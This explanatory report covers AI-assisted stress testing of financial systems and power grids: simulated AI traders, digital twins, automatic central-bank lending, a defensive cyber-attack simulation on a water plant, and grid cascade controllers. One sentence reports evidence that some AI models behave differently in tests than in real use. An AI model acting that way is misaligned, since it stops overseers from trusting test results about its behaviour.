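### Projects and proposals in finance

The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, to study AI traders. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to learn how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The project could improve a stress test's assumptions about how AI traders behave, but it does not test real firms.

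A digital twin of the financial system would be much more ambitious. Breeden suggested in June 2026 that AI agents could combine many kinds of data to work out how current conditions might go wrong, possibly using such a twin to simulate how firms affect each other. She cited an essay by Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 was acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. In an earlier essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu described bank supervision as a feedback mechanism that has become too slow. A single examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. Supervisors usually set their priorities once a year, and Hsu wants them to do so continuously.

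The twin is still a proposal. Central banks have some experience with narrower versions, including Project Danu, in which the BIS explored a digital twin for financial risks from climate change. A twin of the whole financial system would be harder to build than a twin of a power grid, because investors can change their minds, whereas electricity follows fixed laws.

Firms could supply some of the missing information. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of financial firms. An authority could ask each firm's system how it would react to a shock, add up the answers and ask again. In the earlier example of four indebted funds, the second round of answers would already show that the forced sales were growing. The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise stopped after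 two such rounds. Automated systems could continue until no firm wanted to sell any more.

The answers would be reliable only if the systems that gave them also made the trades, which few firms let AI do yet. Breeden also mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

For confidential data, Danielsson and Uthemann also propose federated learning, in which each authority trains a neural network on its own records and shares only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A common network then combines what the authorities have learned. Danielsson and Uthemann consider the weights much less sensitive than the records, although researchers have sometimes reconstructed private data from what participants share in such training. Federated learning is better suited to predicting behaviour than to tracing defaults, since a clearing calculation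 requires exact data on who owes what to whom.

Their most radical proposal is for central banks to lend automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds, because a crisis driven by AI could be over before a committee met. The promise of a loan might prevent a run even if nobody borrowed. In the earlier stay-or-run example, investors run if the system could withstand less than 40% of them leaving. If a guaranteed loan halved the cost of staying, that threshold would fall to 20%, and a system that could withstand 30% of them leaving would survive.

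But faulty data or a flash crash could trigger lending that nobody needs, and firms that expect a rescue may take more risk. Danielsson and Uthemann would require firms to pledge collateral in advance and would lend them less than the collateral is worth. They also describe a version in which the central bank's own AI tests possible responses through the links and carries out the best one, alone or under human supervision. This version would depend on several systems that do not exist yet, so fixed triggers with strict limits seem much safer to start with.

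### An exercise on a simulated water plant

The closest thing to a working cycle of testing and fixing comes from computer security. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, and Anthropic used a language model to imitate cyber-attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. They aimed to find gaps in the plant's defences, adjust the defences and repeat the attack to see whether the changes had worked.

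PNNL (2026) says that defending against one attack with more than 100 steps took three hours with the new system, while most systems would typically need weeks just to reconstruct such an attack. If that is right, defenders could test dozens of changes in the time one test used to take.

The saving is the laboratory's own estimate and comes from a single simulated plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* dates the work to summer 2025 and describes it as a proof of concept. The exercise used Claude Sonnet 4, which has since been replaced by several generations of stronger models, so it would probably go faster now. According to insideHPC's *PNNL Enlists GenAI for Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), an important next step is to have people test the system on other kinds of network. The exercise also covered only the plant itself. To find hidden fragility, the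 testers would have to simulate how the plant's failure would affect everything that depends on it.

### Controllers that learn to limit cascades

AI could also help when the tests have missed a weak point and a cascade has begun. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like the one described earlier, respond as the cascade spreads, usually by disconnecting a line so that power takes a safer route.

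Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained several controllers on 400 simulated cascades and tested them on 100 new ones. Each cascade began with the loss of two random lines. These are the average results for the best controller, compared with doing nothing:

| Test grid | Reduction in lines out of service | Reduction in lost demand |
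|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes, 46 lines | 15.7% | 27.8% |
| 57 nodes, 80 lines | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| 118 nodes, 186 lines | 14.5% | 4.8% |

The count of lines includes those the controller disconnected. Customers benefited least in the largest grid, which suggests the controller may help less in real grids with thousands of nodes. The controller also limited the cascades but did not prevent them. The smallest grid still lost 16 of its 46 lines on average, compared with 19 without control.

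A poor automatic response can be worse than none. On the smallest grid, disconnecting lines at random raised the average to 24, and a rule that disconnected the line with the least effect on the others raised it to almost 26.

How effective an AI defence looks depends on what it is compared with. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, trained a controller to adjust generators while a grid with 118 nodes suffered repeated damage. It succeeded in 97.8% of runs, against 51.7% for random settings. But running every generator at half power succeeded in 97.0%. Over 1,000 runs, the difference is about eight successes, which could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their controller mostly took similar actions, so it may have learned little more than one good fixed setting.

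Zhou and colleagues first trained their controller to do nothing and then let it learn exceptions, which avoided some unnecessary switching. In 1,000 test cascades on a 118-node grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of failed lines but only slightly reduced unserved demand, which had little weight in its score. The researchers recommend quickly simulating each important action before carrying it out.

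That condition is sensible for using such controllers to advise operators. Overload cascades often leave minutes between failures, which is enough time for the check. But Sami and colleagues trained their controller in the DC model, so its training did not cover rising voltages.

### Crises unlike the training data

AI models learn mostly from data on ordinary days. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) warn that the models' predictions of extreme events may be poor or missing. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI cannot detect the most serious threats to financial stability. Supervisors guard against a repeat of past crises, so the next crisis tends to start where they are not watching, and the data that would reveal it arrive too late. People may also trust an AI system with hard decisions because it has done easy tasks well. Danielsson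 compares this to the Peter principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

A simulation does not need records of past disasters if the rules of the network are known. The equations for power flow hold during a blackout as well as before it, and a bank's debts are written in contracts. A shortage of records is therefore mostly a problem for modelling how people and firms behave under stress.

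Even there, ordinary data may be somewhat useful. In *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, Clayton and Coppola (2026) trained a model on nearly $40 trillion in holdings of investment funds and other non-bank investors. In periods of stress, it explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns across assets as traditional methods did. The model's training data ended in 2019, yet it accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020, according to *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from Stanford University's SIEPR.

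This is good evidence that investors' holdings show how they will react to a new shock. But a tenfold improvement on a weak method can still leave most of the variation unexplained. The crash of 2020 also involved familiar kinds of selling, so the result does not address Danielsson and Uthemann's point about threats that nobody has collected data on.

### Firms that react to the test

Firms can learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Suppose a test limits a fund with equity of 10 to assets of 50. The fund buys assets of 50 and signs derivatives contracts that gain or lose as much as another 50 of the same assets would. A 10% fall in prices now costs the fund 10, its entire equity, while a test that covers only the assets it owns would show a loss of 5. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make such loopholes easier to find.

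Regulators can respond by measuring total losses under each shock, whatever the contracts are called, and by varying the shocks. Firms find it harder to prepare for a search over thousands of possible shocks than for one published recession scenario. This advantage would disappear if firms obtained the regulator's model, because they could then run the same search and move their risks to the areas it covered least.

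Coppola points out that a model could show where trouble is likely without showing why, or which policy would help. Even honest investors may react once they know what the regulator is watching. Some may buy vulnerable assets because they expect a rescue, and others may move their risk to a part of the financial system that the regulator cannot see. This is an example of the Lucas critique, which holds that a pattern in past data may break down when a government bases policy on it.

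Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, built this reaction into a theoretical model and found that prediction can still help. Suppose 10 of 100 funds would have to sell in a crisis, and the regulator can demand extra reserves from only 10. If it picks at random, it reaches one of the dangerous funds on average. A good predictor might identify six. If three of those then hide their risk, the regulator has still made three funds safer instead of one, though it may be worse off if the hidden risk is more dangerous than before.

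Clayton and Coppola also find that prediction is more valuable when the regulator understands the effects of its policies. They therefore recommend using AI to decide where to act and economic theory to decide how. This is a convincing answer in principle, but no one yet knows how much investors would react, and Coppola himself says the approach "needs a lot more R&D".

### One model for everyone

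If every authority used the same AI model, they would all overlook the same weaknesses. If two models each miss 10% of dangerous shocks and their errors are independent, both would miss only 1%, while two copies of one model would still miss 10%.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect most institutions to buy AI from a handful of suppliers. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that supervisors will rely on very few tools and trust them too much. A flaw in one of these tools could also let attackers in. In an International Monetary Fund note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn that weaknesses in widely used software and cloud services can threaten the whole financial system.

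Running two separately developed models would reduce the danger. However, Cecchetti and colleagues also want European authorities to pool their resources, which would save money but probably lead to a single system. The authorities could instead share the costly data and computing power and pay two teams to build different models with them. Conventional search programs would be a useful third check because they do not learn from the same data.

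### Repairs that nobody wants to pay for

A stress test achieves nothing if the owner refuses to repair the weak points it finds. Suppose a repair costs £10 million a year and prevents a collapse that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost society £1 billion. The repair saves society £20 million a year on average, so it is worth doing. But if the owner would bear only £100 million of the damage, the repair saves the owner an average of £2 million a year, which is less than it costs.

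Regulators can require owners to make the repair, or spread its cost over everyone who benefits, for example through electricity bills. They used a requirement when they made LDI funds hold larger reserves. Owners may still see a simulated failure as speculative when the cost of the repair is definite, so it would help to show them how the failure unfolds in the detailed model and to start with cheap repairs, such as correcting a relay. A deadline would also help, for regulators as well as owners, since Spain's new voltage rules came too late.

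### Defences that need no search

Some defences work without anyone knowing where the weak point is. In the four-line example, a fifth identical line would let the system survive the loss of any one line at up to 440 MW of demand, compared with 330 MW before. Each general defence has its own limit:

| Defence | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Carries the load of failed parts | The danger is not overload, as in Spain |
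| Capital and cash reserves | Absorb losses and reduce forced selling | The shock is larger than the reserves |
| Stocks | Give buyers time to find substitutes | The shortage outlasts them |
| Ability to split the network | Confines a failure to one part | The parts cannot run alone |
| Fast recovery | Shortens the damage | The first minutes are the most harmful |

Cecchetti and colleagues consider higher capital and liquidity requirements the most pressing response to AI in finance, because crises and cyber-attacks may become faster and more frequent. They add that markets may need circuit breakers that cover more trading and act more often.

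Splitting a network can be very effective if its owner has prepared for it. Suppose a grid has two halves that each consume 500 MW, with 600 MW of generation in one and 400 MW in the other. If operators separate the halves during a cascade, the second has to cut off 100 MW of customers. That is a tenth of the grid's total demand, whereas without the split the whole grid might have blacked out. But the second half needs equipment that disconnects those customers immediately, or it will collapse.

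Recovery is the most general defence, because it helps after any kind of failure, including one that testing missed. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main systems from nothing. One bank could also take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022.

Operators have limited money for these defences. Searching can show where they do the most good, as the influence graph did by identifying ten lines to upgrade in the Polish grid. General margins should come first where the likely kind of stress is familiar. Searches are most useful for deciding where to put the remaining defences and for checking that the margins work as planned.

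### Who should see the findings

A list of a network's weak points would be valuable to an attacker, and the simulation that produced it would be even more valuable because the attacker could use it to find new ones. Testers could keep both on computers with no outside connection, record who uses them and delete findings once the owner has fixed the weaknesses. Refusing to search would offer little protection, since the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone has listed them.

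A finding should go first to the owner who can make the repair and the regulator who can enforce it. Few others need the details. If a dangerous combination involves lines that belong to two companies, fixing one line may be enough, and the regulator can order that repair without revealing the other line to anyone.

A repair can reveal the weakness it fixes. Breeden warns that when a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed it. If attackers need five days for this and a firm needs 30 to install the patch, the firm is exposed for 25 days. But rushing is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption. Physical repairs can take years, so grid owners may need temporary protection, such as a lower limit on power flows, before many people learn of the problem.

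In finance, a warning can cause the failure it describes. If a regulator named four funds that a 1% price fall would ruin, their lenders might withdraw funding at once. It would be safer to have the funds raise their reserves, or to have an emergency lending facility ready, before identifying them publicly.

Complete secrecy would let owners and regulators ignore the weaknesses they had found. To prevent this, software researchers often give a company a deadline, commonly 90 days, before they publish a flaw. Publishing a power grid's flaws in this way would be reckless. It would be better for regulators to publish how many serious weaknesses their tests had found and how many remained after a year, and for an independent auditor with access to the details to check the figures.
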